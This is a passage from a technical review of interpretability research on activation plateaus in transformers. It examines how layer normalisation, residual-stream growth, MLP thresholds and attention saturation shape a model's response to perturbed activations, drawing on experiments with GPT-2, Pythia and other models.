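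Pairs of plausible tokens dominate this sum. After "She poured the milk into the", for example, a small change in the difference between the logits of "cup" and "glass" matters more than a large change among the logits of thousands of implausible words. Xu found that the two most likely next words differ far more along the weak directions than two random words from the vocabulary do.

Results varied widely around this average. The weak directions produced the larger KL divergence in only 47 to 68 per cent of documents, depending on the model, and a tenth of the documents accounted for most of the excess loss. Xu did not test GPT-2 small, whose weakest dozen directions may be closer to a true blind spot. In the models Xu did test, a change along a direction with a small singular value can still noticeably affect the output.

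The effect of a perturbation made earlier in the model also depends on what the other layers read. In *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) gave models sequences of 64 random tokens followed by the same 64 tokens, which a language model normally continues by copying. Over four consecutive layers, they exchanged the components in the weakest-read 5 per cent of directions between sequences, keeping each activation's length constant. In Qwen3-8B, exchanges starting anywhere from layer 4 to layer 20 reduced copying accuracy nearly to zero. Exchanges along more strongly read directions, matched to harm the prediction of ordinary text equally, left copying largely intact. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, copying accuracy fell less, but still more than it did with the matched exchanges.

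These exchanges replace a whole component with one from unrelated text, so they are not small perturbations. But they show that later layers use directions that contribute little to the logits through the unembedding. An early perturbation along such a direction can therefore affect the output through those layers. Kuleshova and colleagues also found that the exchanges changed the loss on ordinary text only slightly in most layers, so a test on web text could miss an effect that appears in copying.

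### Evidence from late perturbations and internal distances

If the logits and softmax hid the effect of early perturbations, they should hide the effect of late ones too. Heimersheim tested this by comparing "real-other" directions, which point from the starting activation towards another real one, with "random" directions, which point towards an artificial one. Perturbing an early layer changed the prediction sooner along real-other directions than along random ones, but this difference disappeared when he perturbed the twelfth layer. This suggests that the output step does not by itself make a model more sensitive to real directions than to random ones.

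The control does not show whether the plateau itself vanished. The difference between the two kinds of direction would disappear if both KL curves rose immediately, which would count against the output explanation, or if both stayed flat, which would support it. Heimersheim described the outcome in one sentence, without curves. One passage of the post also uses "real-other" for starting activations, and if he meant those, the control would bear directly on the contrast that defines the plateau. He later added a note that the baseline might largely explain the early-layer difference between directions, which makes the disappearance of that difference less informative.

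Distances measured before the unembedding are stronger evidence of damping, because neither a large logit gap nor a blind spot in the unembedding can affect them. The L2 contrast between real and random activations that Giglemiani and colleagues found and the flat–steep–flat curves of Janiak and colleagues were both measured on the activation after the last block. In a study of six models, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim likewise describe the L2 response to small early perturbations as near zero.

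Converting logits to probabilities can still exaggerate a difference that the layers produce. Suppose a perturbation moves the final state half as far when applied to a real activation as when applied to a random one, in the same direction and with the same initial probabilities. The logits also move half as far, but for small changes the KL divergence is only a quarter as large. A gentle slope in L2 distance would therefore look flat in KL divergence.

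## What layer normalisation does to a perturbation

Every attention and MLP layer reads a normalised copy of the residual stream, so normalisation acts on a perturbation before the layer can respond to it. If normalisation shrank small changes more than large ones, it could produce a plateau on its own.

### The derivative, term by term

For an activation $x$ with $d$ entries, layer normalisation computes

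$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \hat{x} + \beta, \qquad \hat{x} = \frac{x-\mu\mathbf{1}}{\sigma}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\tfrac1d\textstyle\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^2+\epsilon}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the entries, $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The model learns the scales $\gamma$ and offsets $\beta$ in training, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A very small perturbation $\delta$ shifts the mean by $\mathbf{1}^{\top}\delta/d$ and the standard deviation by $\hat{x}^{\top}\delta/d$. Collecting both effects gives the Jacobian:

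$$J = \frac{\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)}{\sigma}\left(I - \frac{\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}}{d} - \frac{\hat{x}\hat{x}^{\top}}{d}\right)$$

*Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (Emadi, 2026) works out the effect of each term. The term $\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}/d$ subtracts the perturbation's mean, so adding the same number to every entry changes nothing. The term $\hat{x}\hat{x}^{\top}/d$ subtracts the part of the perturbation that points along the centred activation and would only make it longer or shorter. A fraction $\epsilon/\sigma^2$ of that part survives, which is negligible unless the centred activation is almost zero. The rest of the perturbation passes through, multiplied by $\gamma$ and divided by $\sigma$.

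The two subtractions affect only two of the 768 dimensions in GPT-2 small. On average, they remove about 0.3 per cent of the squared length of a perturbation with no preferred direction, so they cannot account for much damping.

Dividing by $\sigma$ has a larger effect. A centred activation of length $r$ has $\sigma \approx r/\sqrt{d}$, so a perturbation perpendicular to it comes out with length $\sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|/r$, ignoring $\gamma$. The normalised copy always has length close to $\sqrt{d}$. Normalisation therefore preserves the perturbation's size relative to the activation, but not its absolute size.

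RMSNorm divides by the root mean square of the entries, $\rho$, without subtracting their mean. Its Jacobian has one term fewer:

$$J_{\mathrm{RMS}} = \frac{\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)}{\rho}\left(I - \frac{xx^{\top}}{d\rho^2}\right)$$

RMSNorm removes changes in an activation vector's length but not changes in its mean. Janiak and colleagues found plateaus in Qwen2-0.5B, which uses RMSNorm, so plateaus do not depend on removing the mean.

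These formulas hold for infinitesimal changes, but the perturbations in the plateau experiments are large. Rotating an activation at constant length, even by a large angle, leaves $\sigma$ almost unchanged, so normalisation multiplies by nearly the same factor at every angle. If the activation turns by 40°, its normalised copy also turns by 40° (before $\gamma$ rescales the entries). The first normalisation after the perturbation therefore cannot have produced the flat stretch that Heimersheim and Mendel saw in GPT-2 small.

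During straight-line interpolation, the midpoint between two activations lies closer to the origin than either end, so $\sigma$ is smaller there and the direction changes faster. For two equally long vectors 42° apart, the typical angle early in GPT-2 small, the direction turns about 15 per cent faster in the middle than at the ends. For vectors 90° apart, it turns twice as fast. This bends a straight response curve into a slight S shape, which is much less steep than the edges of the published plateaus.

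### Changing the length instead of the angle

If layers read only normalised copies, turning an activation should matter much more than lengthening it by the same distance. Vardhan and Teja (2026) tested this in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, using Pythia-410M, an open model with 24 layers. They perturbed the activations of all tokens at each layer from 8 to 15, where activations have lengths of about 15 to 25. In one condition, they lengthened or shortened each activation $h$ by multiplying it by $1 \pm \delta/\|h\|$, where $\delta$ is now the distance moved. In the other, they rotated it towards a random perpendicular direction, choosing the angle that moved it the same distance.

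The model's average loss on 281 sentences from Wikipedia articles was 4.107 before any perturbation, and the perturbations raised it as follows.

| Distance moved, δ | Loss increase from changing length | Loss increase from rotating | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.368 | 42.9 |
| 2 | 0.042 | 0.983 | 23.2 |
| 5 | 0.700 | 3.757 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 3.262 | 7.061 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 5.433 | 7.750 | 1.4 |

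At small distances the result agrees with the derivative. The ratio falls at larger distances partly because rotations soon make the predictions about as bad as they can get.

Changing the stream's length still does some damage because it alters the relative weight of what the next layers add, which changes the stream's direction by the time it reaches later layers. To see how much of the damage passed through the normalised copies, Vardhan and Teja repeated the perturbations but gave layers 8 to 15 the normalised inputs from the unperturbed run. This recovered 29.9 per cent of the loss from length changes and 13.7 per cent of the loss from rotations. With those inputs, the eight layers write the same outputs as in the unperturbed run, so the remaining damage must travel along the skip connections and take effect from layer 16 onwards.

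The ordering reversed on grammar. The model normally assigned the higher probability to the correct verb form in 89.5 per cent of 200 sentence pairs. At $\delta = 5$, length changes reduced this by 20.4 percentage points and rotations by only 1.6. Length changes can therefore disrupt a particular task even though normalisation should mostly remove them. Vardhan and Teja suggest that length encodes a word's depth in the sentence's grammatical structure, although the correlation they report between the two is weak (0.14).

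The pattern also varies between models. OPT-1.3B, which uses standard layer normalisation, resembled Pythia, with a loss ratio of 32.7 at $\delta = 2$. In TinyLlama-1.1B, which uses RMSNorm, length changes did about five times as much damage as rotations at small distances. Vardhan and Teja suspect that the type of normalisation causes this reversal. But both types remove changes in length and differ only in how they treat the mean, so the formulas do not explain the reversal, and some other difference between the models may be responsible.

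The Pythia results show no sign of a plateau. At $\delta = 1$ the rotation is only 2 to 4 degrees, yet it raised the loss by 0.37. The experiment is much harsher than the one on GPT-2 small, because it perturbs every token at eight successive layers, but it does show that normalisation does not force perturbations to shrink. With $\delta = 5$, the distance between perturbed and unperturbed activations grew from 35.9 at layer 15 to 123.8 at the last layer for rotations, and from 12.7 to 38.9 for length changes. Both increases, of a little over threefold, happened after the experimenters had stopped adding perturbations.

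### Dilution in a growing stream

A perturbation can lose influence even if it keeps its full length, because it becomes a smaller part of the stream as the layers add to it. A perpendicular perturbation turns a vector of length $r$ by an angle $\theta$ with

$$\tan\theta = \frac{\|\delta\|}{r}$$

A perpendicular perturbation of length 10 turns a residual stream vector of length 50 by 11.3°. If the vector has grown to length 500 by a later layer, the same perturbation turns it by 1.1°, so the normalised input to that layer changes only about a tenth as much. This report calls the effect dilution.

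The residual stream grows in most models that normalise each layer's input. Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, measured its length in a range of models. In the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, it increased by about 4.5 per cent per layer between layers 5 and 41, or nearly fivefold. A perturbation that turned the stream by 11.3° at layer 5 would turn it by about 2.3° at layer 41 if the perturbation itself did not change. The stream grew faster than exponentially in GPT-2 small, but it shrank over some layers in some EleutherAI models.

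Heimersheim and Turner proposed a reason for the growth in the stream's length. To delete an old contribution, a layer would have to write its exact negative, but the layer receives only a normalised copy of the stream, without direct access to its length. It is easier to write new contributions slightly larger than the old ones, which overshadows old information without deleting it. On this view, an experimenter's perturbation would fade like any other outdated information.

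*LayerRoPE* (2026) calls the growth well known, and *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes the stream's magnitude as "close to free in the forward direction" because each block normalises its input. In *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025), Kan, Li and colleagues trained their own GPT-2 XL and again found growth with depth. With a well-tuned penalty on large weights, however, the growth stayed below the exponential limit they derived.

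How much an activation grows also depends on the token's position. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) reports that in GPT-2 Medium, the length of the first token's activation jumps from about 500 to 3,600 at layer 3, while other tokens' activations stay far shorter. A perturbation of the first token before layer 3 would lose most of its size relative to the activation at that layer. Most plateau experiments perturb the last token, whose activation does not jump this way.

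Dilution cannot explain why the layers immediately after a perturbation react so little, because they read it before the stream has grown much. When Heimersheim and Mendel rotated an activation by 40° after the first block of GPT-2 small, the next block's input differed from the original by 68 per cent of the original's length. If that block had responded in proportion, its output would have changed substantially, and later blocks would have responded to that change in turn. The stream's growth dilutes the original perturbation, but each layer writes its response at the stream's current scale.

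Dilution alone also doesn't explain a flat stretch or a steep edge in the response curve, because it divides small and large perturbations by the same factor and so only lowers the curve. If the experimenter plots the relative distance between two prompts, the factor cancels and the curve remains a diagonal line.

Dilution can still affect how flat a plateau looks. Suppose two prompts have activations 40 apart at an early layer and 300 apart at a late one. A perturbation of length 10 covers a quarter of the early gap. If the layers do not react to the perturbation and it arrives unchanged, it covers only about 3 per cent of the late gap and is barely visible on a plot scaled to 300. The growth of the residual stream may therefore explain why the response inside a plateau looks close to zero, but not why the layers do not react there and react strongly at the boundary.

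There is also little reason to expect stronger dilution around real activations than around random ones. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* reports that activations at the same layer have very similar lengths, and the random vectors in the GPT-2 experiment had the same average squared length as the real ones. Dilution would be stronger around real activations only if the stream grew faster from them.

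Heimersheim and Turner found incidentally that random vectors with mean 0 and variance 1 activated about four times as many neurons in the MLP layers of GPT-2 XL as normalised real activations did. Both kinds of input had the same length, so the difference must come from their directions. But the random vectors did not have the covariance of real activations, so this comparison is less strict than the one behind the plateau result.

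A model built to avoid dilution would allow a more direct test. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) notes that the same update barely affects a long stream but can substantially rotate a short one, and proposes an architecture in which a layer's contribution does not depend on the stream's length. If a plateau appeared in such a model, growth in the stream's length could not be a major cause.

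### What the stability theorems prove

Recent theoretical work asks whether normalisation limits how far a perturbation can spread through a deep network. The answer depends partly on where the normalisation sits. GPT-2, Pythia and most later models use pre-norm blocks, which normalise a layer's input and leave the stream alone. If $J_k$ is the Jacobian of sublayer $k$ including its normalisation, a small perturbation passes through the network as

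$$\prod_k (I+J_k) = I + \sum_k J_k + \text{(products of two or more } J_k)$$

The term $I$ is the perturbation carried forward unchanged. Emadi proves this expansion for attention layers and gives an upper bound on each $J_k$. The other terms can cancel $I$, so the perturbation may not survive. Emadi's example is a chain of steps that alternately add and subtract a fraction $a$ of the current value. Each pair of steps multiplies the value by $1-a^2$, so with $a = 0.5$ only 3 per cent remains after 24 steps. The chain contains no normalisation, so all of the damping comes from these additions and subtractions.

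The original transformer used post-norm blocks, which normalise the stream after each addition, so the factor $\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)/\sigma$ also applies to the carried perturbation. Emadi proves that one part of the post-norm expansion shrinks geometrically with depth if the largest entry of $\gamma$ divided by $\sigma$ stays below 1 by a fixed margin at every layer and token. The proof does not cover the terms that contain attention, and Emadi did not test whether trained models meet the condition. In the paper's experiments, Emadi tracked attention and gradients early in training but did not measure the response to a perturbed activation. Emadi also withdrew earlier claims about depth after reviewers found an error in the derivation.

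Kan and colleagues study the growth of the residual stream. They treat training as a control problem, in which the layers steer the activations towards a target, and derive properties of the optimal solution. For pre-norm models, that solution can contain arbitrarily large layer outputs. Adding a penalty on large weights limits the stream's growth to at most exponential in depth. A third arrangement, Peri-LN, normalises each layer's output as well as its input and is used in Gemma 2 and Gemma 3. They prove that growth under Peri-LN is at most linear. Applying these results to an actual model assumes that training comes close to an optimal solution.

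For Peri-LN models, Kan and colleagues also bound the distance between the final activations that two sets of inputs produce. In the simplest case the bound is

$$W(\text{outputs}) \le C\,W(\text{inputs}) + 4D\sqrt{nd}\,\gamma_{\max}$$

where $W$ is a distance between distributions, $C$ is a constant, $D$ is the number of blocks, $n$ is the number of tokens and $\gamma_{\max}$ is the largest learned scale in the output normalisations. The last term does not shrink when the inputs move closer together. For one token in a model with 12 blocks, a width of 768 and $\gamma_{\max} = 1$, it is about 1,330. Even a tiny input difference could therefore produce a large output difference without violating the theorem. It is a limit on growth, and damping would require a much tighter bound for small perturbations.

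### GPT-2 Large without normalisation

The most direct test is to remove normalisation and see whether plateaus remain. Baroni and colleagues made this possible by replacing every layer normalisation in the GPT-2 models with

$$\mathrm{FakeLN}(x) = \gamma\odot\frac{x-\mu\mathbf{1}}{\bar\sigma} + \beta$$

where $\bar\sigma$ is a fixed number, the average standard deviation at that point in the model. The Jacobian is now $\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)/\bar\sigma$ times $I - \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}/d$, the same for every activation. A change in one token's length no longer alters the scale of what the next layer reads.

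Each replaced normalisation has its own $\bar\sigma$, so deeper layers still divide by a larger number where the residual stream had a larger norm. The replacement removes the nonlinearity of normalisation but still dilutes the perturbation on average.

Making all the replacements at once ruined the model. Baroni and colleagues therefore made them one at a time and fine-tuned after each, starting with the normalisations before the MLP layers and finishing with the one before the unembedding. They also penalised differences in standard deviation between tokens at that last point. After 600 training steps, GPT-2 Large had a loss of 2.638 on OpenWebText, against 2.624 for a control copy fine-tuned for just as long with its normalisation intact.

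Experiments by Baroni and colleagues give a first indication of how much nonlinearity normalisation contributes. They used attribution patching, which estimates the effect of swapping an activation by multiplying the change in the activation by the derivative of the output. The estimate would be exact if everything after the swap were linear. They compared estimated and actual effects in GPT-2 small on 480 prompts, for swaps in the residual stream before each block. Removing normalisation did not make the estimates more accurate, so most of the nonlinearity between those activations and the output must lie in other operations.

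Normalisation still matters in the original model. When Baroni and colleagues removed a single attention head's output from the final activation, an estimate of the direct effect that held the final normalisation's scale fixed was off by about half of the true effect on average. After they replaced the normalisation, the error was zero, as the linear formula implies.

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) tested plateaus in the normalisation-free GPT-2 Large. They took two prompts that differed only in their last token and moved gradually from one prompt's early activation to the other's. To keep the intermediate vectors from becoming unusually short, they rotated the direction and changed the length at a steady rate. They plotted the relative distance of the resulting logits from those of the two original prompts.

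The curves were almost identical with and without normalisation. The altered model has no per-token rescaling, even before the unembedding, so a plateau does not require layer normalisation either inside the blocks or at the end. Baroni and colleagues found that their altered models make more confident predictions, which could by itself reduce KL divergence. Shinkle and Heimersheim compared logits instead, which helps avoid this problem.

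The boundary was slightly less steep in the altered model. Shinkle and Heimersheim suggest that fine-tuning may not have fully repaired the disruption from removing normalisation. They also point out that the model was first trained with normalisation. If normalisation had helped to produce the plateaus, other parts of the model may have taken over that role during fine-tuning. The MLP layers are the obvious candidates, since freezing their outputs in the ordinary model removed the plateau. Six hundred steps is a short time to learn a new mechanism, but the model could have adapted an existing one.

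Shinkle and Heimersheim also found that in the ordinary model the stream becomes shorter near the plateau boundary. Normalisation then divides by a smaller $\sigma$ and enlarges any change there. If the stream were 20 per cent shorter, for instance, normalisation would enlarge the change by 25 per cent. The shortening may itself result from the plateau, because a stream halfway between two settled states is roughly the average of two vectors that point in different directions, which is shorter than either. In that case, normalisation would steepen a boundary that other layers had already created. A model trained from the start without normalisation might not develop this shortening.

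## Thresholds in the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 Large

Heimersheim suggested in his 2024 reply to Chan that thresholds in the MLP layers might cause plateaus. In *Activation Plateaus* (2025), Shinkle and Heimersheim traced the plateaus in GPT-2 Large to those layers, but this alone does not show that thresholds inside the layers cause them.

### From one neuron to a step

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, write the MLP layer of GPT-2 as

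$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\;\mathrm{act}(W_{\text{in}}\,x + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}}$$

where $x$ is the normalised activation and $\mathrm{act}$ applies the same nonlinear function to every entry. Each row $w$ of $W_{\text{in}}$, together with its bias $b$, belongs to one neuron. The neuron's input is $z = w\cdot x + b$, and a perturbation $\delta$ of $x$ changes that input by $w\cdot\delta$.

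ReLU, the simplest nonlinear function with a threshold, returns $z$ when $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose a ReLU neuron's input is −2. Raising it by 1.5 has no effect on the output, and raising it by 3 produces an output of 1. If the input starts at +2 instead, the neuron passes on every small change in full. A single ReLU therefore damps changes on only one side of its threshold, whereas a plateau boundary has a flat stretch on both sides.

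Two ReLUs with the same input direction and opposite output weights produce that shape:

$$s(u) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u-0.25) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u-0.75)$$

This function is 0 until $u$ reaches 0.25, rises to 1 at $u = 0.75$, and stays there. It is flat below 0.25 because both neurons are off. Above 0.75, both neurons are on and respond to every change in $u$, but their responses cancel, so the function is flat there too.

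Four ReLUs can combine a step up and a step down into a bump with a flat top. Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, use such groups of four in a small transformer whose weights they set by hand. It computes functions such as whether a list of bits contains an even number of ones. An attention layer averages the relevant bits, and the MLP layer has four ReLU neurons for each value the average can take. Because the bumps have flat tops, a slightly wrong average would still give the right answer. Thresholds can therefore correct small errors in principle, though a trained model may do something else.

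In a full layer of ReLU neurons, the pattern of which neurons are on divides the input space into regions with flat sides, as *Regime Change Hypothesis* (2026) sets out. A small enough change usually leaves the pattern as it was. Inside one region the layer's Jacobian is constant:

$$J = \sum_{i\ \text{on}} w^{\text{out}}_i\,(w^{\text{in}}_i)^{\top}$$

The response within a region is exactly proportional to the perturbation, so a region is not automatically a plateau. Plateaus also appear to be much larger than these regions, as Janiak and colleagues note. A rough calculation supports this. Rotating a normalised activation by 40° towards a random direction adds a random amount to each neuron's input, with a standard deviation of $\sin 40° \approx 0.64$ times the length of $w$. A random vector of the same length as the activation would produce inputs with a standard deviation equal to the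 length of $w$. The 40° plateau in GPT-2 small is therefore too wide for the simplest explanation, that the perturbation moves no neuron across its threshold. Many neurons probably cross their thresholds inside the plateau, but the combined effect on the output stays small.

### How GELU differs

GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth approximation of ReLU defined as $z\,\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. When a neuron's input $z$ changes by a very small amount, its output changes by approximately that amount times the slope of GELU at $z$.

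| Neuron's input z | ReLU output | ReLU slope | GELU output | GELU slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | 0 | −0.004 | −0.01 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | −0.159 | −0.08 |
| 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.841 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.996 | 1.01 |

A GELU neuron with an input of −1 still passes on 8 per cent of a small change, with its sign reversed. At zero, where a ReLU switches abruptly, a GELU passes on half. Steps built from GELUs therefore have rounded corners and flat parts that slope slightly, and they closely resemble steps built from ReLUs only if most inputs are far from zero.

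It is not clear that most feed-forward neurons in GPT-2 Large act as thresholds. Gurnee and colleagues studied which neurons respond to the same text in copies of GPT-2 that started from different random weights, and found that between 1 and 5 per cent do. These neurons typically have a large negative bias, so their input is usually below zero but occasionally rises far above it, as expected of a detector with a threshold. The inputs of the other neurons roughly follow a bell curve, with no sharp division between off and on. Neurons in models trained with ReLU look more like switches. *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* (2024) reports that only a small fraction of them are above zero for any given token.

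Some evidence suggests that training can make neurons fire in opposition to each other, which a step requires. Balogh (2026), in *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, studied the last MLP layer of GPT-2 small on 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. One rarely active neuron fired for 94.7 per cent of tokens when seven commonly active neurons were all silent, and for 0.5 per cent when all seven fired. None of 1,000 randomly chosen groups of seven common neurons and one rare neuron came close to this contrast, and a GPT-2 with random weights did not show it. However, Balogh compared different tokens and did not follow the neurons as an activation moved gradually from one state to another.

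### What the skip connection requires

Because of the skip connection, a step in an MLP layer's output does not by itself make a step in the residual stream. *Relevant and Irrelevant* (2026) gives the condition for shrinkage when the same MLP layer acts repeatedly near a fixed point. Let $\mu_k$ be an eigenvalue of the layer's Jacobian, meaning that the layer responds to a perturbation along direction $k$ by writing $\mu_k$ times that perturbation. After $n$ layers its size is

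$$[\epsilon_n]_k = (1+\mu_k)^n\,[\epsilon_0]_k$$

For real eigenvalues, the perturbation shrinks only if $\mu_k$ lies between −2 and 0. Inactive neurons give $\mu_k = 0$, which leaves it unchanged. A mild opposing response of $\mu_k = -0.1$ would reduce it to 3 per cent after 34 layers. Layers differ in practice, so these numbers only indicate how quickly weak effects compound. The neurons that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues suspected of deleting information could supply such an opposing response, but only while they are active.

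Thresholds can produce a plateau in *relative* distance without shrinking the perturbation. Suppose two prompts have activations 40 apart at an early layer, and later MLP layers add a further difference of 300 in a perpendicular direction, all of it in a step halfway between the prompts. The final distance between the prompts is then about 303. A tenth of the way from one prompt to the other, the original difference contributes 4 and the MLP outputs contribute nothing, so the relative distance is only 1.3 per cent, even though the perturbation has kept its full length. The plateau depends on the step as well as on dilution, because dilution alone would leave a straight line.

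### Repeating a shallow step

Even a gentle step becomes steep when a network applies it many times. Let $u$ be the position between two states, with 0 for the first and 1 for the second, and let every layer apply

$$f(u) = 3u^2 - 2u^3$$

The slope of $f$ is 0 at both ends and 1.5 in the middle. Applying $f$ once gives a curve close to the diagonal, but applying it repeatedly gives a curve with a steep step.

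| Starting position | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.028 | 0.002 | below 0.001 |
| 0.30 | 0.216 | 0.120 | below 0.001 |
| 0.40 | 0.352 | 0.284 | 0.028 |
| 0.45 | 0.425 | 0.389 | 0.171 |
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.60 | 0.648 | 0.716 | 0.972 |

A point at 0.1 gets close to the nearer end in one step. A point at 0.4 starts close to the midpoint, so it has moved only to 0.28 after two steps and needs three more to get as close to the end as the first point did in one. With each layer, the flat stretches widen and the boundary between them narrows.

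This is only an illustration, since GPT-2 has more than a thousand dimensions and different weights in every block. It also assumes a strong layer. In a network with skip connections, the layer would have to add $f(u) - u$ to its input, which near $u = 0$ means cancelling the whole perturbation. A layer that added a tenth of that would have a slope of 0.9 at the ends and 1.05 in the middle. Thirty such layers would still reduce a small deviation near either end to about 4 per cent of its original size and stretch differences in the middle more than fourfold.

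Depth does not produce the sharpening without those slopes. In the undergraduate thesis proposal *Activation Plateaus in Residual Networks*, Nonaka (2026) tries to explain why deeper networks have larger plateaus using the fact that each layer is continuous. Continuity guarantees that some neighbourhood of an activation ends up near the original output, but that neighbourhood can shrink with every layer. For example, doubling a number is continuous, but doing it thirty times multiplies a small error by about a billion. Nonaka acknowledges that the argument would apply equally to a network with random weights and plans to include training in it.

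### Moving between two prompts

Shinkle and Heimersheim looked for this gradual sharpening in GPT-2 Large, which has 36 blocks. They moved in small steps between prompts such as "The house was big" and "The house was in", using the same method and relative distance as in their test without normalisation.

The curve was flat, then steep, then flat again for some pairs of prompts, and fairly straight for others. Shinkle and Heimersheim show an example of each kind throughout but focus on the first kind.

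They then recorded the curve after every block. It started near the diagonal, and each successive block flattened the ends and steepened the middle. When they varied the block where they inserted the altered activation and always recorded after the last block, earlier insertions gave sharper plateaus. To separate the effect of depth from that of the number of blocks crossed, they also held that number fixed and moved the insertion and recording points through the model together. Crossing more blocks gave sharper plateaus at any depth. For the same number of blocks, early blocks sharpened the curve more than late ones, although plateaus still formed late in the model.

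These curves show the plateau already present inside the model, which counts against any explanation that puts the whole effect at the final normalisation, the unembedding or the softmax. The curves fit the repeated step well, but they would also fit MLP outputs that change in steps and gradually outweigh the original difference, making it a smaller part of the total with every block. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later relied on the effect of depth when they perturbed six newer models near the start and measured the response near the end, but they did not check the block-by-block sharpening itself in those models.

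### Attention could do it too

Attention can produce plateaus because softmax, which converts attention scores into weights, saturates. Once one score is far above the others, raising it further changes the weights almost not at all. With two tokens, the weight on the second is $1/(1+e^{-D})$, where $D$ is its score minus the score of the first. If $D$ rises steadily from −8 to 8 as the experimenter moves between two prompts, the second token has 1.8 per cent of the weight a quarter of the way along, 50 per cent at the midpoint and 98.2 per cent at three quarters. If $D$ ranges only from −1 to 1, the weight rises almost linearly.

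In a comment under the post, Shinkle constructed one vector that attends strongly to the third token of a prompt and another that attends strongly to the sixth. Moving from the first vector to the second gave an attention output with clear plateaus. He also pointed out a second source of curvature, the last token's score with itself. When only the last token changes, its scores with earlier tokens change in proportion, because only the query (the attending token's side of the comparison) changes. Its score with itself depends on the product of the query and the key, which both change.

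Shinkle and Heimersheim used a freezing test to check whether this happens in the model's ordinary operation. At every block, they replaced the attention layer's output with its average over all the steps between the two prompts. Attention then contributed the same vector at every step, so any variation in the curve had to come from the rest of the model. The plateaus hardly changed. When they instead froze the MLP outputs in the same way and let attention vary, the plateaus disappeared.

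Attention can therefore create plateaus but is not needed for the ones in these prompts. The experiment limits what attention can contribute because only the last token differs. The information available from earlier tokens is the same at every step, and the attention layers can only change how they mix it. A perturbation at an earlier token can reach the final prediction only through attention, and softmax saturation might matter much more in that case.

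Finlayson and colleagues have indirect evidence from Llama, OLMo and Qwen models that the context matters little. In some experiments, they removed every token except the one under study and the start-of-text marker. Activations from ordinary text still lay in a region where a block lengthens the residual stream vector only modestly, surrounded by regions where the block lengthens it much more. The results were similar with the full context. They attribute error correction mainly to the MLP layers, citing their own observations and Shinkle and Heimersheim's, but they report no freezing test. Removing the context also leaves the attention layers running, and these can still attend to the two remaining tokens.

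### Sensitivity at the boundary

Shinkle and Heimersheim next measured how strongly each MLP layer's output depends on its input, using the Frobenius norm of the layer's Jacobian at every point between the prompts. The norm was low on the plateaus and peaked at the boundary, where the activations at successive steps were also furthest apart. The peak was broad in early blocks and narrow in late ones. Shinkle and Heimersheim point out that some of this narrowing follows from the plateau itself, because earlier blocks have already pushed most of the intermediate points towards one end or the other, leaving few near the boundary.

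They used this to explain the plateau. Each MLP layer is more sensitive somewhere between the two prompts than it is near either of them. These sensitivities roughly multiply from block to block, so the peak in sensitivity grows taller and sharper with depth. Inputs in the insensitive stretches end up with very similar outputs, which produces the plateau.

The last part of the explanation leaves out the skip connection. Ignoring attention and normalisation, each block multiplies a perturbation by $I + J$, not $J$, so insensitive layers leave two nearby activations as far apart as they were. The Frobenius norm of $J$ can't show whether a layer damps or amplifies a perturbation, because it ignores sign. A layer with $J = -I$ would cancel every perturbation and one with $J = I$ would double it, but both have the same norm. The norm also averages over all directions, while the movement between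 two prompts follows one. Shinkle and Heimersheim suggest measuring the derivative along the direction of movement, which would be more informative here. A component of that derivative pointing against the movement would be evidence of cancellation.

High sensitivity at the boundary could by itself produce a plateau in relative distance. If the blocks together stretch the middle tenth of the path to 30 times its length, leave the rest unchanged and keep the path straight, the total length grows from 1 to 3.9. The first 45 per cent of the movement then accounts for less than 12 per cent of the final distance, so the curve looks flat even though no perturbation on the plateau has shrunk. Plotting absolute distances near each prompt, block by block, would distinguish a compressed plateau from a stretched boundary. The L2 measurements show a near-zero response to small perturbations, which suggests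 that stretching is not the whole explanation, but they come from different models and different kinds of perturbation.

Finally, Shinkle and Heimersheim measured threshold crossings directly. They recorded whether each MLP neuron's output was above or below zero, counted how many changed sign between successive steps, and divided by how far the layer's input had moved, since larger steps would cross more thresholds anyway. In nearly every block, the rate of sign changes rose only at the boundary, an increase they describe as medium-sized. It did not rise for the pair of prompts without a plateau.

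This is what an account based on thresholds predicts, but with GELU a neuron's response doesn't change abruptly when its input changes sign. The neuron passes on about half of any small change both just before and just after the crossing. If many neurons cross together, their contributions could shift the layer's output substantially or mostly cancel. The count doesn't separate these cases because it weights every neuron equally, regardless of what it writes to the residual stream. Shinkle and Heimersheim propose repeating the analysis on OPT, a model family that uses ReLU, where each sign change abruptly alters the Jacobian.

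### From the MLP layers to thresholds

The freezing experiment shows that in GPT-2 Large, for the prompts tested, a plateau appears only if the MLP outputs can vary. With those outputs frozen, the skip connections, attention layers and normalisations together produce a nearly straight curve.

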